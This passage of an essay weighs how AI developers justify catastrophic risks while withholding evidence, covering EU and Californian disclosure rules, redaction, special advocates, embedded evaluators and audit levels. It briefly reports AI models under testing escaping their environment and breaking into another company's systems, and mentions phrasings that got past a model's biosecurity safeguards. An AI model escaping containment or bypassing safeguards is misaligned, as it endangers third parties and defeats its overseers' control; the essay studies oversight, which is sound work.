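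By contrast, the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out what developers of the riskiest general-purpose AI (GPAI) models commit to if they sign. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it meets the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information or access to a model.

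A signatory gives a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts the model on the market. The regulator may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith and has an interim report. The signatory may redact the regulator's copy only where national security law requires it. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and all the test results that bear on the risk. For each relevant test, the signatory also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that the regulator can interpret the results for itself.

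The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike Californian law, the Code does not require the signatory to describe and justify each cut. A European regulator should therefore know far more about the evidence than a Californian one, but readers of the published summary may know less than Californian readers about what was left out.

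A developer also does not have to write the European report, or the transparency reports required in both American states, for a model it never offers to outsiders. In California, the Office of Emergency Services should still receive a summary of the model's risk if a large developer has assessed it, but the developer does not have to tell the public about the model.

### A redacted paragraph on biological tests

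Suppose a developer has tested whether its model helps beginners make biological weapons and has included a paragraph on the results in its full assessment. Forty volunteers without training in biology tried to write instructions for one step in growing a dangerous virus. Twenty had the model's help, and 12 of them wrote instructions that an expert judged workable, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The paragraph names the step and describes two ways of phrasing a question that got past the model's safeguards. It concludes that the risk is low because all 40 volunteers failed at a later step.

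In California the developer could cut the name of the step and the two phrasings to protect public safety, and few people would object. Cutting the figures would be harder to justify. Knowing that 12 people succeeded with help and 3 without would not help anyone grow a virus, though the developer might argue that publishing the figures would advertise the model to people who wanted to grow one. If the developer cut the whole paragraph, it would have to put a note in its place. It might write that it had removed the results of a biological test because they could help someone make a weapon. Readers would then know that the test existed, but not that the model had quadrupled the number of successes or that the reassuring conclusion depended entirely on the later step.

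The developer might not need a note explaining its redactions. SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, and a summary can leave material out without redacting anything. For example, a developer could write, "We tested whether the model helps beginners make biological weapons and judged the risk to be low." The main legal constraint on such a sentence is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which does not apply if the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The duty to explain redactions therefore mostly affects developers that choose to publish detailed documents, and a developer that publishes only generalities may avoid it.

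The same would happen in New York from January, unless the new office used its powers to ask for more. Neither state would require that an official receive the paragraph. If the test were part of an assessment of internal use, officials would get a confidential summary, which might omit the 12 and the 3.

A developer that had signed the European Code would have to give the AI Office the entire paragraph, explain how it had run and scored the test, and include five samples of the model's answers. The samples must be chosen at random, so the developer could not pick five harmless ones, and the Office could ask for more if five seemed too few. An official could also ask how far the volunteers got with the later step and whether a more determined group might have managed it. If an American secrecy law covered the name of the step, an American developer could remove it even from the Office's copy.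 The European public might read only that the developer had tested for biological risks and found them acceptable, with no sign that anything had been removed.

### Developers apply the rules to themselves

The main objection to this view is that the party imposing the risk decides what the public may know about it. A court would not let a driver accused of speeding decide whether the radar reading was too sensitive to show. In the redaction example, the developer wrote the paragraph, stands to profit from the model, and chooses both the ground for the redaction and the wording of the note.

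Governments apply secrecy rules to themselves too, but they usually have opponents who want to expose them and successors who will inherit the files. Even for governments, these checks may not be enough. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) observes that elections can restrain officials only if voters, or the officials' rivals, have the information to judge their performance. A developer faces no election, and although its rivals would like to see the hidden material, the rule lets it keep trade secrets so that they can't. When a British parliamentary committee chair asked for evidence missing from METR's October report, Anthropic itself decided to refuse.

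The best reply is that a public rule makes the developer state its reason for an omission, and other people, including some of its own employees, can check that reason. A safety researcher who knows what the paragraph contained can compare it with the published note and see whether "public safety" was the real reason for cutting it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law and report this to the state's attorney general. The developer also has to keep the original, so an investigator could later compare the two texts. A developer that expects this has some reason to write honest notes.

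Readers outside the company can also use the notes to question what it withholds. Chinen, who writes about government secrecy, recommends asking hard questions of anyone who claims to need it, and heavily discounting the claim if the answers are poor. He asks whether adversaries already know the secret information and how much the decision depended on it, and both questions apply easily to AI. A biologist could ask a developer whether the step it refuses to name is already in textbooks. People would also notice if every company cited public safety to withhold results that universities routinely publish.

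Self-assessment can work for taxes, partly because the tax office audits some returns and can demand receipts. SB 53 requires developers to keep comparable records but creates no routine audit. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, probably after a tip from an employee. The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company liable to pay it. New York's maximum is $3 million for repeat violations. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest in Europe, where a regulator already has the withheld paragraph and can judge whether removing it from the public summary was reasonable.

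Even there, the regulator is mainly assessing the developer's risks and safeguards, and the Code gives the public no right to challenge a particular removal. A legislature that took second-order publicity seriously could fix this fairly easily. It could require a reason for every cut, as California does, send the original to a regulator, as the EU does, and let the regulator order publication when the reason was bad. Companies would complain that regulators leak, and some probably do, but a company that already sends such reports to the EU has a weak case for saying it can't send them to California.

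### Whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion

Even if the developer applied the rule perfectly, cutting only what was dangerous, giving its true reason and filing the original, readers would not know whether the redacted paragraph supported the claim that the risk was low. A redaction rule is based on the harm that information could do if released, not on what it proves. The developer could have printed the same note if the model had made no difference to the volunteers, or if all 20 of those who used it had succeeded.

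For biological tests, a rule that allows redactions for public safety may even work against the reader. The more a model would help someone make a weapon, the more dangerous its answers are to publish, and the stronger the case for redacting them. An honest developer with a harmless model would have less to redact. A long redaction is therefore, if anything, a slightly worrying sign, though it could also mean only that the testers described the virus in detail.

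A defender of second-order publicity can answer that the public should approve the standard of evidence as well as the rule for secrecy. Before running the test, the developer could announce that it would not release the model if the volunteers who used it did more than twice as well as the others. People could then debate whether that threshold was too high and, if they accepted it, authorise the decision without seeing the result. This would be an improvement, because it would stop the developer from inventing a reason to go ahead after seeing that 12 volunteers had succeeded with the model and 3 without it. Under that standard, it would have had to hold the model back, whatever happened at the later step.

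But nobody could tell from the announcement whether the developer had kept to it. If the developer published a report that the model had passed, readers would have to trust that the hidden figures were below the limit, that the test was fair, and that nobody had quietly dropped the volunteers who did best. Only someone who has seen the records can confirm this, and the Californian and New York laws do not require that anyone outside the company see them.

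## The view that trusted inspectors can examine secret evidence for the public

On this view, the public does not need to see the evidence for a grave risk as long as an independent, competent inspector who is loyal to the public examines it and reports honestly whether it supports the decision. This would let someone check a developer's secret figures when publishing them would be dangerous.

Few people could judge a model's test records, so most would depend on experts even if a developer published everything. An inspector inside the company may also be a better judge than an outside expert with the same documents, because she can question the person who designed a test, run it again, and ask what the documents leave out. She can also read material that nobody should publish, such as instructions for making a weapon. Shareholders already rely on auditors to check a company's accounts against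 invoices that shareholders never see. The strict view holds that people at risk must be able to examine the justification for that risk, and a defender of inspection can answer that they do so through the inspector, who acts as their agent.

But the public needs a reason to believe that its agent has the qualities the argument assumes, and she cannot prove that she has them by showing her work.

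### Courts, legislators and leakers

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Rahul Sagar looked for someone who could examine state secrets for the public. He accepted that democracy allows citizens to delegate this job to judges and legislators, but he doubted that such delegation works.

One difficulty is that the executive runs the intelligence agencies, so it can limit what its overseers learn. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee found out from the news that the president had authorised wiretapping without warrants. One of them, Ron Wyden, would often say, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." American judges can examine classified documents for themselves when someone sues for their release, but they have nearly always accepted officials' predictions that release would cause harm, reasoning that officials have the full context and judges do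 not. They tend to check whether the government followed the right procedure rather than examine the substance of its claims.

Better access might solve this problem, and Sagar noted that legislators and judges in Germany, Norway and Canada see more. His deeper objection concerned the overseers' independence. Alexander Hamilton had argued that a legislature would always contain at least one member sharp enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to tell the voters. On a secret committee, that member must keep quiet, and the committee must settle disagreements by a rule such as majority vote. A majority from the government's own party may help hide the government's mistakes, while an opposition majority may release secrets to embarrass the government. Oversight therefore gives overseers the same opportunity for abuse that officials had, and although some will resist it, citizens cannot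 tell which ones.

Sagar expected little more from an independent regulator, because whether a secret is reasonable is often a political question, and the regulator would also answer it in secret. He thought regulators suited domestic policy better, because people there have enough information to judge whether the regulator is impartial. AI falls in between. Anyone can test a released model and compare the results with an inspector's report, so an inspector can earn or lose a reputation in public, but outsiders can't do this for a model the developer keeps to itself.

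Leakers do not depend on the good faith of the people who keep the secrets. Sagar pointed out that Americans learned about the wiretapping and the secret transfers of prisoners from newspapers, not from committees. A leaker often has information that overseers lack, but neither the leaker nor the reporter is elected or has public authority to release it, and a state can hardly permit its officials to disobey its own classification rules. Readers also have to trust an anonymous source whose motives they do not know. Sagar thought that competition between news organisations could expose some bad reporting, but left open whether leaks do more good than harm. An employee who leaks from an AI company defies an employer rather than an elected government, which weakens the objection about legitimacy, but readers still have to trust an anonymous source.

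### Bellaby's independent authority

In *Too Many Secrets?*, Bellaby (2019) also worried that politicians who learn secrets as overseers enter what he called the circle of secrecy, where the public can no longer watch them. They then work among people who believe that preventing a threat always matters more than informing the public.

Bellaby's solution borrows from the just war tradition, which holds, among other things, that a legitimate authority must decide on war and that war must be a last resort. He wanted an independent body of experts and representatives from across society to serve as the legitimate authority over intelligence secrets. He interpreted last resort as a burden of proof on the agency. It would have to persuade this body that it needed to keep a piece of information secret, and could not just wait for outsiders to ask for its release.

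Shifting the burden of proof is probably the more useful half of the proposal. When Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for the material missing from METR's October assessment, he had to argue for the release of pages he had not read, and Anthropic decided whether to release them. Under Bellaby's arrangement, Anthropic would have had to defend each cut to an independent panel that had read the missing material.

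Sagar's objection also applies to the panel, since its members would see the secret evidence too. Bellaby could answer that they would have less reason than politicians to hide a failure, because they would have no election to win and no agency to defend. That seems right, but it only makes them more likely to be trustworthy, and the public still could not check whether they were.

### How a special advocate works

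British courts have tried something similar for individuals. *An inherent jurisdiction to protect the public interest* (Scott, 2016) describes public interest immunity, the ordinary way to protect sensitive evidence. A judge may let the government withhold a document if disclosing it would harm the public interest more than help it, but then neither side can rely on the document. If withholding it would make a criminal trial unfair, the judge must order fuller disclosure, even if the prosecution then drops the case. This is very close to the strict view, which allows a developer to keep evidence secret but not to use it as grounds for imposing a risk.

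The rule has a cost, because some civil cases cannot go ahead without the missing evidence. A closed material procedure avoids this by letting a court rely on evidence that one party never sees. Scott notes that it departs from natural justice by definition, and that courts therefore need authority from Parliament to use it. The excluded party gets a special advocate, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

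1. The government divides its case into open and closed material, and gives the open part to the person and their lawyers.
2. A government law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints an independent lawyer with security clearance as the special advocate.
3. The advocate reads the open material and can discuss the case freely with the person.
4. The government gives the advocate the closed material. From then on, the advocate may not discuss the case with the person unless the court allows it, and the government can object. The person can still write to the advocate, who can do little more than acknowledge the letter.
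5. In hearings that exclude the person and their own lawyers, the advocate argues for moving closed material into the open and challenges whatever stays closed.
6. The judge decides the case, and may put some of the reasons in a judgment that the person never reads.

The advocate represents the person's interests but is not responsible to the person, who cannot give orders or complain about tactics they never saw.

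The ban on communication causes most of the trouble. Suppose the closed file contains an allegation that a man met a bomb-maker in a Leeds café on 3 March. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him, and he does not know that the date matters. In 2011, many special advocates, whose role was meant to make closed proceedings fair, told the government that such proceedings were inherently unfair.

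### Why the courts required a gist

In February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *A v United Kingdom* on the cases of eleven men Britain had detained without charge as suspected terrorists. The court accepted that a special advocate could do a lot to make up for a detainee not seeing secret evidence, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

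The court then considered what each man had learned of the case against him. Some knew they were accused of buying particular telecommunications equipment, or of meeting named suspects at stated times and places, and the court thought they could answer those accusations. Two others knew they were accused of raising money for terrorism. One had seen evidence of large sums passing through his bank account, and the other of his helping to raise money through fraud, but the evidence connecting the money with terrorism was secret in both cases. The court held that these two, and two more who faced only general allegations, had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention.

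Four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this reasoning in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. The case concerned control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a trial. The judges held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to instruct the special advocate effectively. The government could keep its sources and the details secret, but it could not rely mainly on closed evidence while giving the suspect only general assertions.

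The government argued, reasonably, that if the secret evidence is overwhelming, telling the suspect about it will not change the outcome and may endanger an informant. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, replied that a court often cannot be confident that disclosure would make no difference, because it has not heard what the suspect would say. Lord Hoffmann thought the European Court was wrong, and agreed with the result only because he believed Britain had to follow its ruling.

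When the courts require a gist, the government must provide it, however important the secret is. If it refuses, it has to give up the evidence or the case. The Home Secretary revoked AF's control order rather than tell him more. British judges do not require a gist in every closed case, though. In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed the Home Office to withhold one from an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. The courts have been most demanding when someone could lose their liberty, and people exposed to a catastrophic risk could lose at least as much.

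### The gist of a catastrophic risk assessment

When an inspector examines an AI company's secret evidence for the public, people anywhere in the world are in a position similar to a suspect's, although they aren't accused of anything. Someone who knows why the evidence is wrong may be unable to see it and point out the error to the inspector.

The two men accused of raising money knew a lot about the case against them but not the link on which it depended. Similarly, readers of Anthropic's February report knew that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on an internal suite, but not whether the tasks resembled real research closely enough for the score to be meaningful. Without publishing any of the tasks, Anthropic could have provided a gist that described the kinds of task, how the model typically failed, and the best reason to doubt the result.

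The imaginary developer that gave 40 beginners a biological task could also publish a gist, writing that the model had quadrupled the number who completed one step in growing a dangerous virus, and that it rated the risk low only because all of them had failed at a later step. A virologist could then ask the inspector whether the volunteers could have paid a commercial laboratory to do the later step. She would not have known to ask this if the developer had written only that it judged the risk to be low.

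The weakest point of the analogy is the outsider's knowledge. A suspect knows better than anyone where he was on 3 March, but most of the public has no special knowledge of an AI model. A gist would mainly help scientists and people who run systems that the model might attack, such as hospital networks. There are far too many of them to meet privately, so an inspector would need to publish the gist early and invite comments before reaching a conclusion.

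Sometimes even the gist would be dangerous to publish, for example if it revealed that a neglected method of attack works. Courts would then let the developer keep the secret but not rely on it. Requiring a public gist combines the strict view with inspection, because the developer must publish the main line of argument and leave the dangerous details to the inspector. This seems better than pure delegation, because outsiders can at least correct an inspector who has missed something.

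A special advocate also argues before a judge who can quash the government's order. An inspector at an AI company usually has nobody to appeal to except the company.

### Four levels of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a system of outside auditors with deep access to developers' confidential information. They argued that transparency alone could not produce justified trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They also wanted auditors to state how much confidence each audit deserved, and defined four levels of assurance for this.

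| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; queries to versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least; samples of test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
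| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Auditors at the limited level take most of what the company tells them at face value, and even at the moderate level they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The public can therefore learn rather little from a competent, honest audit about whether the company itself is honest. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. They guessed that a limited audit would cost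 $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

The paper also recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without a good reason, much as a financial auditor can decline to approve accounts after failing to see the records. This protects the public better than reporting only on what the auditor was able to see. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good reason, and the paper calls for a fair process to arbitrate such disputes.

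### Inspectors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, ideally with about the same access as the developer's own risk staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught this. The example is strong, though Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do such work.

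Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out what an assessor might then tell the public:

- nothing, not even that the assessment took place
- that it took place, with its purpose and dates
- a summary of the findings, the access the assessors had, and the main uncertainties
- a detailed report that also gives the evidence and reasoning

If inspectors tell the public nothing, they are not its agents in any useful sense, although the company may still fix some faults. Announcing only that an assessment took place could be worse, since people may mistake it for approval. A good summary might give the public the gist if it identified the assumptions the conclusion depended on. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrow categories of sensitive information. The assessors would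 keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

Developers might be more willing to take part if they could withdraw before publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. But a developer would mostly want to use it when the findings were bad, which is when the public most needs them.

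They also suggest that if the developer ignores serious concerns, an assessor could take them to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to a government. Only the government could fill the judge's role, and they concede that such a route may be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

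Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators will examine the material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". This is almost exactly the view discussed in this section. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

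According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that a developer could redact material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is a broad category. METR could publish the conclusions of its October assessment, but redactions removed most of the most informative evidence. The lack of a veto therefore does not guarantee that the public will get the gist of the evidence.

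In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had already argued in September that METR was not. He wrote that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. He also questioned METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thought an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The disclosure is to METR's credit, and the field is so small that an assessor with no such ties might also lack the necessary skill. His point about authority is harder to answer. American regulators station at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep examiners inside the largest banks, and the companies cannot legally send them away, whereas METR came in at Anthropic's invitation.

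OpenAI's terms are narrower. In September it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' written-out reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and says its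 access is not "employee-like".

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. However, the agreement bars it from publishing any results, even a gist, about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders can learn least about by other means. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee also hears disputes about access. It may well be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

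Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors without being forced to choose any. Both the criticism and the praise are fair. Transluce's openness about its terms is also valuable, because it lets readers see which questions Transluce could not answer.

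Neither company's arrangement quite gives the public an agent of its own, because the companies chose METR and Transluce and can decline to invite them back. Both inspectors do have reputations to protect and good reasons to be honest. The government likewise appoints special advocates, but they work under a statute and before a court.

### What cryptography can prove

Cryptography can replace trust in an inspector for a few narrow claims. A developer can publish a short code computed from a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and any change to the weights would produce a different code. The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model with that code produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a record of the software it ran, but people then have to trust the chip and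 its maker. Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation in their highest level of assurance. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure areas of Nvidia chips to hide the evaluator's test from the company and the company's model from the evaluator. The trial has so far used only small systems.

These methods could show that an inspector had tested the model the company actually uses, or that nobody had altered its answers, but not that the test was hard enough, that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, or that the danger will take the form they expected. Even if Anthropic proved to everyone that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, people would still have to judge whether a model with that score could do a junior researcher's job.

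## The view that necessity can justify acting on secret evidence

Defenders of the necessity argument hold that secrecy is legitimate when a state cannot protect a vital public interest without it. For example, a government that learns of an attack planned for tomorrow may not have time for an inspector to review its evidence. Defenders think officials in that position may act on what they know, even if nobody outside the government can check it.

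Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, finds two versions of the argument. The first is that a country may need secrecy to survive. If it published its troops' positions during a war, the enemy would know where to attack. The second is that a government may need secrecy to get things done. This version rests on the cases that troubled Thompson, in which either a policy would fail if everyone knew its details or officials could not reach a decision in public.

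Both versions descend from reason of state, an old doctrine that allowed rulers to break moral and legal rules when the state's vital interests required it. Modern defenders argue that survival is itself a democratic good, since a conquered people cannot govern themselves. This lets them avoid saying that democracy stops in an emergency. Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". On his view, Americans gave up some control over their government during the war and kept their democracy in return. A defender can add that an official who sees a danger but does nothing, because she cannot show anyone the evidence, has also made a choice for everyone.

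### Threshold deontology

Most people think it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to save two others. Far fewer are sure that it would be wrong to kill one to save a million. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would accept both killings because each saves more lives than it takes, while strict deontologists, who think some acts are wrong however much good they do, would reject both.

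Threshold deontology is the position in between. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes a threshold constraint as a ban on a kind of act that holds only up to a certain point. If that point were 1,000 lives, a threshold deontologist would refuse to kill one person to save 999 but would think it permissible to kill one to save 1,000. Nobody believes in a figure that exact, but many people's judgements about emergencies roughly follow this pattern.

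For secrecy, the rule is that anyone who exposes people to a grave risk must show them the evidence. Sparing a minister embarrassment would not justify breaking this rule, but preventing an attack on a city might.

A catastrophe would cross any sensible threshold, but often both acting and failing to act risk one. A government may fear an attack if it does nothing and a nuclear war if it acts. The theory then implies only that the duty to show the evidence no longer settles the matter, and that someone must compare the two dangers. That comparison depends on the secret evidence, so the public is no better able to check it than before.

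### Mokrosinska's objections

Mokrosinska's main objection is that the threshold will not stay fixed. Citizens disagree about how much must be at stake before the government may break a rule, so in practice the government sets the threshold. When an unforeseen threat arrives, officials conclude that they can deal with it only by lowering the threshold, and they then judge the next threat by the lower one. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet, whom she cites, asks readers to imagine a list of every emergency that would justify suspending the law, and then an emergency that is not on it. The government can say that the new emergency is so pressing that it must suspend the list too.

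She has some evidence that this happens. British ministers may block the release of official documents in "exceptional" cases, and they used this power to withhold the minutes of Cabinet discussions before the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, warned that requests for the most important minutes would then always count as exceptional. After terrorists attacked the Bataclan theatre in Paris in 2015, the French government took emergency powers and soon used them to put climate activists under house arrest. The idea of a vital interest has also broadened. A 1989 British law made the security service responsible for safeguarding the country's economic well-being, which could cover many company secrets.

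She also objects that necessity, even when it is real, gives a secret no democratic authority. Authority depends on reasons that someone can give before acting, and she thinks nobody can state in advance what an emergency will require. A government's secret may still have authority because the right body decided on it under the right rules.

In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, she allows that such an act may still be "vindicated", a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen. The act remains wrong, but in hindsight the community has no reason, all things considered, to regret it. She leaves open how a community would express this. Courts might decline to punish the officials, for instance, or voters might forgive them.

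Vindication works poorly for catastrophic risk. If someone takes a one in ten chance of killing everybody, there is a nine in ten chance that the public will come to no harm, and otherwise nobody will be left to judge the decision. So the public would have to judge the gamble by what the gambler had reason to believe at the time, and for that it needs the evidence.

The defender's best reply is that emergencies cannot be as lawless as Mokrosinska says. If an official can be right to break a rule in an emergency, she must be able to recognise the emergency, and then someone can write down what she should look for. Following the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, Mokrosinska answers that circumstances covered by a rule are no longer exceptional. She adds that a rule about when other rules apply would need a further rule, and so on without end.

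This doesn't seem to follow. Traffic law lets ambulances go through red lights without needing an endless series of further rules. A legislature can allow an emergency exception without listing every emergency, and can make it expire after a month unless a court renews it. Mokrosinska points out that judges usually defer to governments in a crisis, so the court would have to be more willing than most to refuse. That is a reason to build better courts, but it does not show that no limit is possible. Her objection is much stronger against people who judge their own claims of necessity, as AI companies mostly do when they decide what to withhold.

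### Hazardous information and faster rivals

Technology supplies two reasons for secrecy that do not depend on a sudden emergency. One is that the information is itself dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorted such dangers by what people learn:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a capable reader can work out alone. Merely learning that a nuclear bomb is possible helps someone who wants to build one.
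- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a great many options to search through, and a warning about the worst of them shortens the search.

Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The other reason, which Anthropic gave to Parliament, is that disclosure may help less careful rivals build dangerous systems sooner.

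The worry that disclosure would help rivals is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to build the systems. Bostrom describes a country so far ahead in weapons that it has little to fear. If it can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond what its enemies have, developing each new generation sooner mostly speeds up its enemies too, and both sides reach the most destructive weapons earlier. He thought such a country might do better to slow its own research. An AI company that expects its methods to spread through departing staff or imitation is in a similar position. Keeping a discovery secret slows its rivals a little, but the company might slow them more by not making the discovery at all.

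Bostrom also distinguishes an enemy hazard, where information strengthens someone who might attack us, from a competitiveness hazard, where it strengthens a competitor. A company's loss of intellectual property is a competitiveness hazard. He warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### Four secrets

Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, offers a way to separate these motives. When he asks whether a war is proportionate, he counts every harm it would do, including economic damage, but only the benefits that serve the cause that justified it, which excludes a boost to the economy. By the same reasoning, if a company keeps a secret to protect the public, the money it saves does not help justify the secrecy.

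If a model writes, during a test, a protocol for growing a dangerous virus, publishing that protocol would raise the risk to everyone for as long as copies survived. It would cost the company almost nothing, since the company does not sell protocols. The case for secrecy is therefore very clear, but it applies only to the protocol, not to the number of volunteers who succeeded with the model's help.

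A security weakness, such as a flaw in hospital software, is dangerous to publish mainly until someone has fixed it. After that, publication helps other hospitals check their own systems, and the only remaining harm is embarrassment. Weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards may last longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", which are techniques for bypassing those safeguards. It proposes to score a jailbreak partly by how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do. The same test is useful for deciding what to keep secret, because hiding a technique protects nobody if existing tools can already do the same thing.

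When a company keeps a training method secret, it is hard to tell whether the secrecy serves the company or the public. Publishing the method would probably cost the company money. It would increase the risk of catastrophe only if rivals did not already know the method, would use it to move faster, and would become more dangerous as a result. Any of these conditions could be false. A rival may have hired an engineer who knows the method, and if the method makes models more honest, its spread might make everyone safer. A developer that wants to withhold a method on grounds of public safety should explain why it expects publication to increase the risk.

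Finally, necessity gives the least support to hiding the overall estimate, for example that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, yet this is the item that the people exposed to the risk most need. Nobody could learn from that number how to build a weapon or train a model. A high figure might suggest to rivals that the model is powerful, but they would usually learn that anyway when it was released. Publishing the figure could cost the company money, because customers might leave and legislators might step in. But they would be reacting to the risk, which the people exposed to it are entitled to do.

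### Necessary secrecy and necessary risk

Suppose a developer proves that it must keep the transcript of a test secret because publishing it would help someone make a pathogen. The developer still has not shown that it must release the model or train a more powerful one. It could do neither, just as a laboratory that cannot safely describe an experiment can decide not to run the experiment.

Anyone who relies on necessity to justify imposing a risk has to show separately that publishing the evidence would do grave harm and that not taking the risk would do grave harm. The two claims are easy to confuse because in wartime both are often true. A country under invasion, for example, has to fight and also has to hide its plans.

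Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, which Bostrom considers a reasonable fear at the time, though it proved unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join for that reason, but that he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and that the Allies could defeat it without one. By then he had lost his reason for working on the designs, although they were still as dangerous to publish as before.

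Bellaby's principle of last resort requires people to try less harmful measures before more harmful ones, and forbids them to skip ahead for convenience. A developer can delay a release, test for longer, give the model to fewer people, or keep selling the old one. To show that the risk is necessary, it would have to explain why none of these less harmful measures would be enough.

The usual argument for necessity is that a less careful rival would otherwise develop the technology first. Much of the evidence for this, which concerns the rival's progress and habits, should be safe to publish. A developer that keeps a dangerous transcript secret can therefore often make a public case for running the risk, even though it cannot make a full public case that the risk is small.

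A state that relies on an informant usually cannot show the public that doing nothing is dangerous, because it has to hide the evidence. The necessity argument is strongest in these cases, but the public is also least able to tell a real necessity from an invented one.

### Secret grounds for stopping

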